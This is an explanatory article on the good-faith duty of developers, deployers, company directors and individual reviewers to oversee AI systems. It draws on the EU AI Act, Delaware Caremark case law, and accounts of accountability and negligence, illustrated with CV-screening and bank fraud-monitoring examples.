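# The duty to oversee AI systems in good faith: what it asks of developers, deployers and individuals

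## What does it mean to oversee an AI system, and who has to do it?

The duty to oversee artificial intelligence (AI) requires people and organisations that build or use AI systems to monitor those systems and step in when something goes wrong. Versions of it appear in ethics guidelines, company law, AI statutes and court decisions. Unlike the duty to pay for harm afterwards, it applies while a system is running, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Carrying it out in good faith means doing so honestly and with real effort.

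The European Union's AI Act, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reprints as it now stands, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Much of the need for oversight comes from this inference. A programmer can read the rules of an ordinary payroll program and say why it paid someone a given sum, but it is often impossible to find out why an AI system produced a particular result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. That makes it hard to tell whether the system has treated someone unfairly, for instance in a hiring decision. People therefore have to judge such a system largely by how it behaves.

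### Oversight and control

For the purposes of this duty, overseeing an AI system means watching what it does, judging whether that is acceptable, and being able to correct or stop it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly describes human oversight as the mechanisms by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adds that the supervisor is at least one natural person (a human being, not a company) who typically has the authority to influence the system, which they need to correct or stop it.

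Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, define oversight more narrowly. They object that regulators and researchers use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably, and they draw on management research to distinguish the two. In that research, control is "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", whereas oversight means monitoring what others do without doing it oneself. Applied to AI, control is operational and works before or during the system's use to prevent failures. Oversight happens either after the event or at the level of policy and management, where people detect failures, repair the damage and give others a reason to avoid future ones. A car's fuel injection, for example, runs too fast for any person to supervise, so engineers control it by building limits into the machine. Accident reports and the right to appeal an automated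 decision to a human being are forms of oversight.

Oversight and control overlap when the aim is prevention. On this account, software that flags unusual behaviour is part of oversight, but it prevents nothing unless somebody can act on the alarm, which is control. The classification also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. Managers can describe the inspector as overseeing the system from outside or as part of it.

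The broader meaning of oversight, which includes the power to stop the system, works better for a duty because there is little point in obliging someone to watch a system they cannot affect. The narrower distinction still helps identify what is missing. A company may have many filters and hard limits but nobody who checks whether they are the right ones, or it may have dashboards and quarterly reports but nobody who can stop the system.

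Anyone who oversees an AI system has to be able to recognise when it fails. Manheim and Homewood distinguish two reasons why reviewers miss mistakes. Some reviewers are fallible, and a further review will catch part of what they missed. Others lack the understanding needed to see a particular kind of mistake, so more review of the same sort does not help.

### Developer, deployer and overseer

Suppose a vendor sells a tool that reads and ranks job applicants' CVs. An employer buys the tool, and one of its recruiters reviews the rankings before anyone gets an interview.

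The vendor is the developer, which the AI Act calls a "provider". A provider is any person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether for money or for free. The employer is the deployer, a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The recruiter is the overseer, the individual whose job is to check. The Act's list of definitions doesn't include this role.

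The vendor can see the training data, the design and the test results on thousands of CVs. If the tool marks people down for a career break, only the vendor can trace the fault and retrain the model. The vendor also tells the employer, in the instructions for use, what the tool is for and how to use it properly. But the vendor isn't there when recruiters use the tool, so it may never learn that they treat a score of 60 as a pass mark, even though nothing in its tests supports that cutoff.

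After the tool ranks applicants, the employer knows who got an interview, who got the job and who complained. Over a year it can compare the rankings with the applications and find, say, that hardly anyone over fifty reaches an interview. The employer cannot repair the model, but it decides whether to use the tool and for which jobs, how many CVs a recruiter must get through in a day, and whether a recruiter's disagreement with the tool has any effect.

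The recruiter sees the fewest applications, but in the most detail. Only the recruiter sees an applicant's CV alongside the tool's ranking, and can notice that the tool has treated a foreign nursing qualification as no qualification, then move that applicant up the list. But a recruiter who reads twenty CVs at a time can't see a bias that appears only across ten thousand. The recruiter also has no say over the tool's design and probably little over the day's workload.

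None of them can do all the oversight alone, so the Act sets separate duties for developers and deployers. An organisation's role depends on what it does, and one organisation can hold two roles. For example, an employer that builds its own CV-screening tool and puts it into service under its own name is legally both a provider and a deployer.

### Where the person stands

How much the recruiter can do also depends on where the employer places the recruiter in the process. There are three usual arrangements.

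One arrangement, commonly called "human in the loop", has a person approve each decision, so that no invitation or rejection goes out until the recruiter has confirmed it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* follows Baum and Laux's *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) in calling this role constitutive, because the process yields no output without the person's contribution. In principle this is the strictest arrangement, but approval can turn into a formality. Manheim and Homewood describe systems that include a human "to check a box" although nobody designed the system to use that person's judgment.

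With a "human on the loop", the tool sends out invitations and rejections by itself while the recruiter watches and can block or change them. Baum and Laux call this role corrective, meaning that the person is outside the normal chain of events but can prevent, modify or override its results. The main constraint is time, because the overseer has to understand an output and act on it before it does damage. Manheim and Homewood note that some systems are too fast for that and others too poorly understood. Even when people monitor a system continuously, failures still occur through human error, miscommunication and alert fatigue, which is reduced attention caused by too many alarms. Their examples are aircraft flight guidance, which crews may use only within specified altitudes, speeds and weather, and medical infusion pumps, which have fixed dose ranges.

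In the loosest arrangement, a person sets limits beforehand and reviews samples afterwards. The employer might forbid the tool to reject anyone who holds a required licence, let it run for a month, and then have the recruiter read fifty of the rejected CVs. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* classes periodic review as "asynchronous" on-the-loop oversight, in which correction comes after the act, and expects it to become more common because it scales better as systems grow more autonomous. Its value depends a good deal on whether anyone can undo the mistakes it finds. Manheim and Homewood note that a bank can reverse a fraudulent transaction if it discovers the fraud in time. But by the time the recruiter discovers that the tool wrongly rejected an applicant, somebody else may have the job.

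Baum and Laux see the constitutive and corrective roles as two separate types of work, so neither is simply a stronger or weaker version of the other. The difference has legal consequences. The EU's data protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and lawyers widely read it as calling for a person in the loop. Baum and Laux argue that the AI Act's article on human oversight requires a structurally different form of involvement. They also caution that, in every arrangement, putting a person in the right position is typically necessary for effective oversight but not enough.

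One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A recruiter who has agreed with the tool ninety times may not read the next CV carefully. The AI Act names this bias, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* lists vigilance against it among the abilities that the Act's oversight rules require.

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks and take actions with little human input, add to the difficulty. If the vendor sold an agent instead of a ranking tool, the agent might search for candidates, write to them and book the interviews. The recruiter would then be reviewing a series of completed actions rather than one list.

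### The EU AI Act in outline

The AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by risk, into four levels by the European Commission's count. It bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. High-risk systems are lawful but must meet strict requirements, including human oversight. A third level carries transparency duties; chatbot providers, for example, must make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine. The Act largely leaves all other systems alone. A system can be high-risk because its intended use appears in a list covering eight areas, including employment, credit and policing, or because it forms part of a regulated product such as a medical device. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment of 8 July 2026 known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for listed uses from 2 August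 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Its preamble gives delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities as the reasons. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that one standard was published that month and the rest are still under development.

CV-screening is one of the listed uses, so as of December 2026 the vendor and the employer have about a year before the high-risk duties bind them. They may have longer if the tool is already on the market, because the amended Act applies to most older systems only once their design changes significantly. (Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) One duty that concerns the recruiter already applies, though the amendment weakened it. Developers and deployers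 previously had to ensure, as best they could, that staff who work with AI had sufficient "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use it in an informed way. They must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows a new sentence under which they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual.

The vendor cannot avoid the high-risk class by arguing that a recruiter makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) place CV-ranking tools in that class even where recruiters can review and override the rankings, because the rankings are still a primary input to the decision. The class depends on the tool's purpose, which human involvement does not change. At most, a provider may use the type and degree of human involvement to help show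 that a tool performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The draft also describes background-check software that labels some applicants "high risk". Human review is formally part of the process, but in high-volume hiring an employer may exclude those applicants before a caseworker opens their files.

Someone who never checks an AI system's output can still meet a duty to oversee it on paper. Suppose the recruiter approves two hundred rankings in an afternoon without reading a CV. The employer's records will contain a named reviewer, a working override button and two hundred approvals. Apart from any timestamps, the records would look much the same if the recruiter had spent a fortnight reading every CV and agreed with the tool each time. Manheim and Homewood similarly argue that a company does not demonstrate meaningful supervision by stating that there is a human in the loop.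 They say its claims are "indistinguishable from performative safety-washing" unless it publishes its case for why its methods are sufficient or lets outsiders review that case.

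## What does good faith add to a duty of oversight?

A recruiter who approves two hundred AI rankings without reading them can leave the same records as one who reads every CV. They differ in what they were trying to do and how seriously they tried. The first recruiter breaches a duty of good faith by only pretending to check the rankings, but the second does not breach it just because a mistake gets through.

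### Honesty and reasonable conduct

Lawyers use "good faith" for both honesty, which depends on what a person believed and intended, and reasonable conduct, which depends on what a fair observer would expect of someone in that position.

The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on sales, bank payments and other business dealings that US states have adopted, defines good faith as "honesty in fact and the observance of reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing", as reprinted in CALI's *Article 1 Sections*. The drafters' commentary, in CALI's *Official Comments to Article 1*, explains that the general definition used to require only honesty, and only merchants dealing in goods also had to meet the standard of fair dealing. Later amendments extended that standard to nearly everyone the Code covers. California's frontier AI law similarly excuses a developer's misleading statement about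 catastrophic risk if the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

According to the commentary, "fair dealing" concerns how fairly someone behaves, not whether they took ordinary care. A bank clerk who misreads a cheque has been careless but not unfair.

A recruiter who thinks the ranking tool is worthless, but signs off its rankings because a manager wants the numbers, is dishonest. A recruiter who sincerely believes that glancing at the applicants' names counts as a review is honest, but no fair observer would call that a review. The Code's idea of fairness needs some adapting, because it governs the two sides of a bargain, while an overseer takes on a task that other people rely on. Accepting the task and then making no real effort is unfair to those people, so fair dealing requires some effort from an overseer.

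### Means, results and degrees of fault

Civil-law countries, particularly France, distinguish duties of means from duties of result. A courier who promises to deliver a parcel has a duty of result, and breaks it if the parcel never arrives. A doctor normally has only a duty of means, which is to treat the patient properly, and doesn't break it merely because the patient dies.

Overseeing an AI system is mostly a duty of means, because nobody can promise to notice every fault in a system whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. Some related tasks are duties of result. For example, a company that must report an incident by a fixed date meets that duty only if it reports the incident by then.

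The law also sets different levels of fault for liability. Under strict liability, a person pays for the harm however careful they were. A person is negligent if they took less care than a reasonable person would have, even if they meant well. Gross negligence is a more extreme lapse, which Delaware's courts treat as close to recklessness in company cases. Bad faith is worse still, because the person knew of the duty and consciously disregarded it.

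Negligence and good faith both concern effort, so both fit a duty of means, but they differ on honest incompetence. Someone who sincerely tries and does the job badly may well be negligent, but they have not acted in bad faith unless they did so little that it hardly counts as trying.

### How Delaware's courts built the duty

The fullest legal account of good-faith oversight comes from Delaware, where a large share of big American companies are incorporated. Its courts have worked out what company directors owe when employees break the law or endanger people without the directors' involvement.

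In these cases shareholders sue the directors on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. Normally the shareholders must first ask the board to sue. They can skip that step if they show that too many directors couldn't decide impartially whether to sue, for example because those directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. Most of the rulings therefore decide only whether a complaint may go forward, and when a claim "survives", the shareholders still have to prove it.

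The line of cases begins with one about Caremark, a health-care company with about 7,000 employees. It paid doctors for consulting and research, some of whom prescribed its products or referred patients to it. US law forbids paying for referrals of patients on the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid. Prosecutors charged the company, which pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid a total of about $250 million. Shareholders said the directors had failed to supervise the staff.

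In *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996), Chancellor Allen approved a settlement that gave the shareholders new compliance procedures but no money, because the claims were so weak. Caremark had an internal audit plan and a guide to contracts with doctors, which lawyers tended to review every year. Its outside auditor had found no material weakness in its controls, and experts had told the directors that the company's payments to doctors were lawful, though open to challenge.

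In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court said that directors with no cause for suspicion need not set up "a corporate system of espionage". In Caremark, Allen read this to mean that directors may assume their employees are honest, but not that they can do without information. They must try in good faith to ensure the company has a reporting system they consider adequate. They decide how detailed it should be, and only "a sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise oversight" would show a lack of good faith. This is a duty of means, so directors can meet it even if violations occur. Allen accepted that no sensible system catches every violation, and he did not infer fault from the size of Caremark's losses.

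The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Cleary Gottlieb's *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Extremely Heavy Burden to Hold Directors Liable* recounts that employees of the bank AmSouth had failed to file legally required suspicious-activity reports, and that the bank agreed to pay $50 million in fines and civil penalties. The shareholders' claim failed largely because of a review by the accounting firm KPMG, which their own complaint relied on. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Stone v. Ritter* (2020) reports that the review found AmSouth had an officer in charge of anti-money-laundering work. The directors had set up a system, and nobody had shown them a warning sign that called for action. Gibson Dunn (2006) quotes the court as saying that, in that situation, judges look at what directors did to set up reporting and do not second-guess them after a bad outcome.

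Under *Stone*, directors can breach the duty in two ways. They can fail completely to set up a reporting system, or set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. Both require that the directors knew they were not doing their duty, according to the passage that Compliance Week reprints. Allen had earlier written more broadly of violations that directors "should have known" about.

The court also made good faith part of the duty of loyalty, whereas Allen had discussed oversight as a matter of care. Delaware allows a company to exempt its directors from damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty or bad faith, so an oversight claim against directors with such an exemption has to allege bad faith. *Stone v. Ritter and the Expanding Duty of Loyalty* (2011) places good-faith cases between the two traditional duties, describing them as cases where something has impaired the directors'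 objectivity, though less than in an ordinary conflict of interest.

For years almost no such claim survived. Then shareholders of Blue Bell Creameries sued after its ice cream caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The trial court dismissed the suit because managers had reported to the board on the company's operations. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a unanimous Supreme Court reversed that decision (Strine, 2019). Blue Bell had some food-safety programmes and nominally complied with federal rules, but according to the complaint, as JD Supra summarises it, the board had no food-safety committee and no process of its own for handling the subject. Managers had received test reports that found listeria in some plants, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them.

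*Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (Atkins and Lockwood, 2019) reports that Strine allowed directors wide discretion over the design of a monitoring system but required them at least to make "a good faith effort—i.e., try". AmSouth's directors had done that. Blue Bell's directors allegedly had not done so for food safety, the most important risk for an ice-cream maker to monitor. Atkins and Lockwood say that the ruling didn't change the law. But it did show that routine compliance lower down in a company does not replace effort by the board.

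In January 2023 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, extended the duty to officers, the senior managers who run a company day to day. It refused to dismiss a claim that McDonald's head of human resources had ignored signs of sexual harassment among staff. An officer's duty covers the officer's own area and includes reporting serious warnings upwards. A few weeks later the court dismissed the claim against the company's directors because they had responded to the warnings that reached them.

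Boeing's directors have faced oversight claims twice in the same court, with different results. The first suit followed the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) explains that the court let it proceed in 2021 because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and received no regular safety reports. The parties settled for $237.5 million, paid to the company, and reforms that included a safety committee of independent directors.

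On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet and left eight people with minor injuries. Workers had removed four bolts to reach faulty rivets and never put the bolts back. Shareholders sued again. They couldn't allege that the board had no system, since directors had discussed safety at every meeting and the new committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. They argued instead that the directors had ignored dozens of red flags, and filled 95 pages with extracts from the board's own papers.

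Zurn (2026) dismissed *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* on 13 August. According to Zurn, a red flag must make the need to act so clear that ignoring it implies conscious disregard, and it must resemble the harm that followed. Many of the supposed red flags, such as an inexperienced workforce after the pandemic, were business risks, which courts leave to directors' judgment. Others never clearly reached the board. For example, board papers mentioned investigation letters from the aviation regulator, but the complaint didn't show that directors knew what the letters were about. Reports of debris left inside aircraft had no connection with the missing bolts. The board did know that workers were wrongly certifying production steps as complete, but managers were retraining staff and looking for the causes.

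The Boeing ruling may be stricter towards shareholders than other recent ones. Yim, Cohen and Weiden, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, read it as a return to the older view that Caremark claims rarely survive, while Wachtell Lipton (2026) sees it as reaffirming existing law.

### When AI does the monitoring

According to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026), as of 14 May 2026 no Delaware court had decided a claim that directors failed to oversee AI risk. The Boeing decision in August was not about AI either, so the rest of this section argues how the cases would apply to AI.

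Many companies now use AI to look for fraud, watch for legal violations and filter internal complaints. Pierluigi Matera, a professor of corporate law, argues in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that this does not change the legal standard. Directors still breach their duty only through bad faith, and they do not have to understand how a model works internally. But the ways they can show good faith do change, because the software now determines which problems anyone hears about.

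*Algorithmic Oversight*, a companion piece by Matera, recommends that directors know where the company relies on AI to detect risks, put a named manager in charge of each important system, and get regular reports on its performance and limitations. Delaware law protects directors who rely on experts in good faith, but a board that buys a monitoring tool, leaves all the monitoring to it and never reconsiders may lose that protection.

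If the tool misses something, directors have had no warning to ignore, but there can be warnings about the tool itself. Matera's examples include model drift, in which a model gets less accurate as conditions change from those reflected in its training data, an unexplained fall in the number of alerts, and a steady alert rate while regulators and whistleblowers are reporting more trouble. Directors who learn of such signs and carry on as before may be consciously disregarding a risk.

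This reading of the cases seems right, except on *Stone*. Matera cites it as a case about directors who failed to respond to repeated violations, but the claim failed, and the court was discussing what good faith means when there are no red flags. *Marchand* and the first Boeing ruling support the argument better.

Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0*, are less confident that the old framework will still work. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess decisions that directors made in good faith and on proper information. The rule assumes that the directors made the decision themselves. Montagnani and Passador argue that if a board merely adopts the output of a system that it doesn't understand and never questions, there is no human judgment for a court to respect, and the rule protects directors who have abandoned their job.

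They think directors should have to demonstrate "stewardship" over the AI they rely on, but they do not propose a new duty. Stewardship includes knowing enough about the technology to question it and looking for risks in advance. They also worry that the EU AI Act's documentation requirements will encourage what the sociologist Michael Power called "rituals of verification", in which producing records replaces thinking.

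Matera agrees with Montagnani and Passador on much of what a good board would do, but they differ over what a court should accept as proof. Matera recommends minutes, performance reviews and documented validation, though a board could produce all of these without anyone thinking about the system. Boeing's directors won largely on such records, so Matera's view is probably the better prediction of what a Delaware court would do. Montagnani and Passador still give courts a good reason to read the records more closely, for instance to see whether any director asked a question that changed what the company did.

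### A fraud monitor that misses cases

Suppose a bank uses an AI model to flag payments that may involve fraud or money laundering. Staff investigate the flagged payments and file the reports the law requires. Over a year, the model misses several hundred payments by one criminal group, and the regulator fines the bank.

In the best case, the directors had the model tested before the bank adopted it and put the chief risk officer in charge of it. Every quarter they read a report on its performance, which included the results of human investigators' checks on a random sample of payments the model had passed. The criminals used a method that nobody had seen before. The directors have acted in good faith, regardless of the size of the fine.

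Now suppose the directors bought the model based on the vendor's presentation and never discussed it again. No committee is responsible for it, and nobody has to report to the board about it. This looks like the Blue Bell case. The bank has a monitoring tool, but the board has made no effort to find out whether it works.

That conclusion depends on the law requiring the bank to look for these payments. If the model only protected the bank's own money from thieves, the directors would have neglected a business risk. Zurn cites an earlier ruling that how much to spend on preventing crimes against the company is a business question, unless a statute or regulation requires otherwise. Delaware's courts have never held directors liable solely for failing to monitor a business risk.

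Cases are harder when the directors have some information. Suppose the quarterly report shows that alerts have fallen from 900 a month to 300 while the number of payments has risen, and that other banks are complaining more often about stolen money passing through the bank's accounts. If the directors ask about this, and the chief risk officer explains that the vendor has retrained the model to reduce false alarms and that a new test is under way, they can accept the answer in good faith even if it turns out to be wrong. If they ask nothing, quarter after quarter, they are no longer really overseeing the model. A court might not find bad faith, however, because after the 2026 Boeing ruling shareholders would have to show that the figures pointed clearly to lawbreaking or serious harm to the company.

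Directors clearly fail to act in good faith once they understand the problem and choose to leave it. Suppose the head of compliance tells them in writing that the model misses a third of the payments the bank must report, and they put off replacing it for eighteen months because closer checks would drive away profitable customers. Yim and colleagues describe a 2025 ruling on Regions Bank with similar facts. The directors there allegedly responded to warnings about illegal practices by planning how to replace the revenue they would lose, and delayed ending the practices for a year and a half while they did so. The court found that this supported an inference of bad faith.

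The board fails just as clearly if its directors refuse to let investigators check a sample of the payments the model passed, because they don't want a written record of what the model missed. They would know less than any of the other boards, but only because they chose not to find out.

Finally, the chief risk officer might see the bad test results and remove them from the board's papers. The directors could still be acting in good faith, but the officer would not be. Since the McDonald's ruling, shareholders can bring an oversight claim against the officer alone.

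### Is good faith too low a bar?

Boeing's directors received reports in 2022 and 2023 that workers were wrongly certifying production steps. According to the second, the company's remedies had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". Zurn still found no sign of bad faith, and wrote that directors are not liable if they "believed they were reasonably performing their duties". By that standard, a well-meaning board that understands little about AI could supervise a dangerous system badly for years without being liable.

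Courts rarely get to examine how directors behaved. An $8 billion suit against Meta's directors and officers reached trial in July 2025, and a summary on CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* page describes it as perhaps the first such claim involving a public company director to get that far. The parties settled on the second day. Delaware also has a commercial reason not to demand more of directors. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) notes that other states are trying to attract Delaware's companies by arguing that the state isn't friendly enough to directors.

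Allen defended a test that makes it hard to hold directors liable, arguing that a stricter duty would punish honest failure. Capable people would be less willing to join boards if they risked paying personally for every loss that looked avoidable afterwards, and those who did join would avoid worthwhile risks. He also quoted an older opinion in which Judge Learned Hand asked, "Must a director guarantee that his judgment is good?" Hand reasoned that shareholders who wanted better judgment could have elected somebody else.

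Zurn's opinion suggests a further reason, which matters more for oversight. If every worrying report could later be used as evidence against the directors, they would have a motive to receive fewer reports. A board is more useful when it wants to hear bad news about its AI systems than when its lawyers advise it not to ask.

These are good arguments against holding directors liable for honest mistakes, but they don't excuse directors who never learn enough to do the job. Trying to oversee an AI system includes learning what one needs to know, or getting help from someone who knows it. A director who realises that nobody on the board can interpret the model's test results, and does nothing about it, can no longer claim to be trying. This judgment doesn't require hindsight, because it depends on what the director knew at the time.

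Allen's reasons also concern the relationship between directors and the shareholders who elect them, so they are much weaker when applied to anyone else. A job applicant rejected by a faulty CV-screening tool did not choose the vendor's directors and would receive nothing from a suit on the vendor's behalf. To protect that applicant, the law needs other rules, such as negligence and product liability, that can make the company pay even when its directors meant well.

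## How does responsibility for oversight differ from accountability and liability?

It helps to distinguish responsibility, the duty to watch an AI system, from accountability, the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it, and from liability, the damages or fine that the law may impose. A job applicant rejected by a faulty CV-screening tool might say that the employer was "responsible" and mean any of the three: that the employer should have been watching the tool, that it owes the applicant an explanation, or that it has to pay.

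### A duty that exists before anything goes wrong

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished four meanings of "responsible" with a story about a sea captain, which Karin Boxer examines in Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain's position made him responsible for the safety of everyone on board (role-responsibility). He got drunk every night of the voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship (causal responsibility). Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was of sound enough mind to answer for them (capacity-responsibility). The courts held him responsible for the deaths (liability-responsibility).

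The duty to oversee an AI system is a role-responsibility. The captain had this kind of responsibility when the ship left port, before anyone drowned. A role in Hart's sense can be informal. If two friends on a mountain agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps, each has a responsibility. But Hart doubted that a soldier's order to pick up one piece of litter counts, because a responsibility usually calls for care or attention over a long period. Reviewing a tool's rankings month after month requires that kind of attention.

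Hart also described a responsible person as someone who takes duties seriously, thinks about them and makes "serious efforts to fulfill them", which is close to good faith. Boxer thinks this is a separate sense of the word and points out that nobody can be irresponsible without first having a responsibility. A recruiter who approves rankings without reading them is irresponsible only because checking them is the recruiter's job.

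Van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond Control*, call this kind of duty forward-looking. It is an obligation to see to it that something happens, judged before it has happened. They borrow the philosopher Robert Goodin's account of "seeing to it", which is very nearly a description of oversight. A person must be satisfied that some process will produce the result, check from time to time that the process still works, and change it if it doesn't.

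Their example is the director of a public transport company, who has to hire qualified drivers, buy safe vehicles and have them inspected. If a storm then causes a crash that harms passengers, the director has still fulfilled the duty, which requires only being able to keep passengers safe in normal circumstances. On Goodin's account, a director who did none of this would have failed in the duty even if no bus crashed, because nobody made sure that passengers were safe.

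Cane argues in *Role Responsibility* (2016) that the responsibilities of public office rest on authority rather than on physical and mental capacity. The same seems true of a recruiter, who cannot be fully responsible for a ranking that the employer forbids them to change.

### Accountability needs someone who can ask

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum" in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about public bodies in the European Union, but the definition fits companies too. A forum can be a court, an auditor, a professional association or a superior. The recruiter's forum is probably a manager, and the employer's might be an equality regulator or an employment tribunal.

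Suppose the employer publishes yearly figures on the age and sex of the applicants its tool put forward. Bovens would call this transparency rather than accountability. The figures may be useful to a forum, but publishing them doesn't oblige the employer to answer questions. Giving rejected applicants an address to write to isn't accountability either if nobody has to reply. Accountability also requires the possibility of some consequence, because without it the actor is only volunteering information. The consequence need not be a fine. Bovens also counts bad publicity and the work of ombudsmen, who often cannot impose penalties themselves.

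People also use "accountability" more loosely. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a term of praise for organisations that behave well, from accountability as a mechanism for holding them to account. A company that calls itself accountable for its AI may be praising its own conduct without answering to anyone for it. French, German and Dutch, among other languages, have no exact equivalent of the English word, which adds to the confusion.

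Calling someone to account requires only a reasonable suspicion that they were in control of what they did, whereas blaming them requires that they really were. Van de Poel and Sand imagine a person who slaps a friend in the middle of a conversation. The friend may fairly ask why, even if the explanation turns out to be a seizure. Similarly, an employer can owe an applicant an explanation for a strange ranking without having done anything wrong.

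Although accountability concerns past conduct, it affects how people act before they are called to account. Bovens notes that many actors anticipate criticism from the forum they answer to and adjust their conduct. If a manager picks three rejected CVs every Friday and asks the recruiter to explain the rejections, the recruiter is more likely to read the other CVs.

When many people have contributed to a decision, a forum may struggle to find out whom to question. Political scientists call this the problem of many hands. According to Bovens, the forum can treat the organisation as a single actor, make the person at the top answer for everyone, hold any member answerable for what the organisation did, or judge each person by their own actions. Bovens finds individual judgement the fairest for punishment, because an official who ordered misconduct is guiltier than one who only processed the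 data. But outsiders usually cannot tell who did what, so a rejected job applicant is better off questioning the employer as a whole, which can then question the recruiter.

### Four cases

Whether an organisation meets its duty to oversee does not determine whether it will be held liable. For example, an employer with a duty to watch how its CV-screening tool treats applicants could fulfil that duty and still be held liable, or neglect it and never have to pay.

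The employer meets its duty of oversight by testing its CV-ranking tool, giving recruiters time to read CVs and power to change the rankings, and comparing the results for different groups every quarter. The tool misreads one CV with an unusual layout, the recruiter misses the error, and the applicant loses an interview. The employer is unlikely to be liable, because it took reasonable care and discriminated against nobody.

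An employer can meet its duty of oversight and still be liable. Suppose a vendor's update makes a hiring tool mark down applicants with career breaks. The employer finds the fault at its next quarterly check and goes back to the old version, but by then the tool has rejected far more women than men for seven weeks, for no good reason. Discrimination law in many countries forbids practices that put one group at an unjustified disadvantage, even if nobody intended it, so the employer may have to compensate the women affected.

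**The employer breaks the duty and is liable.** Another employer never compares the results and ignores letters from older applicants who keep getting rejected within minutes. If the tool discriminates by age, the employer has both failed to oversee it and broken the law. The vendor may be liable as well. *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (Petrin, 2026) describes *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a US court indicated in 2024 that a vendor could face discrimination claims because employers had delegated hiring decisions to its tool.

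**A duty can be broken without creating liability.** Suppose a recruiter approves two hundred rankings without reading a CV, the employer never checks, and the rankings happen to be sound. Nobody has suffered a loss, so nobody can sue. Choi (2024) gives a similar example in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*: a driver who runs a red light without hitting anyone may get a traffic ticket but has not committed the legal wrong of negligence. A regulator could in principle impose a similar penalty on the employer. But the AI Act's oversight duties for CV-screening do not apply yet, and once they do, the regulator will still have to discover the breach before it can act.

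People who neglect oversight can avoid liability even when their neglect hurts someone. US courts often dismiss negligence claims for purely financial loss, as Choi explains, and a rejected job applicant has usually lost only income. Under the *Caremark* line of cases, company directors who supervise badly but in good faith also avoid liability.

Liability is a poor guide to whether anyone oversaw an AI system, because people can neglect that duty without causing harm. Accountability works better in those cases. Before any applicant has lost anything, a manager or an auditor can ask how a recruiter reached two hundred decisions in one afternoon.

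### Negligence and the cost of checking

To win a negligence case, a claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a legally recognised injury. Choi explains that courts would usually expect the same basic knowledge from an unpaid hobbyist who builds models as from a paid expert. Following industry practice is not enough if the whole industry is careless. Choi suggests that the more lenient standard courts apply to doctors may suit AI better while methods are still changing fast. Under that standard, courts compare a professional's conduct with established practice in the field and accept that there may be several schools of thought.

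US courts often work out what is reasonable with a formula from Learned Hand, the judge whose defence of directors Allen quoted in *Caremark*. A party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the useful comparison is between the cost of the precaution and the reduction in expected loss. Suppose, with invented numbers and leaving aside the rule about financial loss, that a CV-screening tool has a 5% chance each year of wrongly shutting out a whole group, which would cost those applicants $2 million. The expected loss is $100,000. Comparing the results for different groups every quarter would cost $30,000 and cut the chance to 1%, reducing the expected loss to $20,000. The check reduces the expected loss by $80,000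 and costs only $30,000, so an employer that skips it is negligent.

The employer could also pay a second recruiter $30 an hour to spend ten minutes rereading each CV, which would cost about $50,000. If this cut the remaining chance from 1% to 0.5%, it would save only $10,000, so the formula would not require it.

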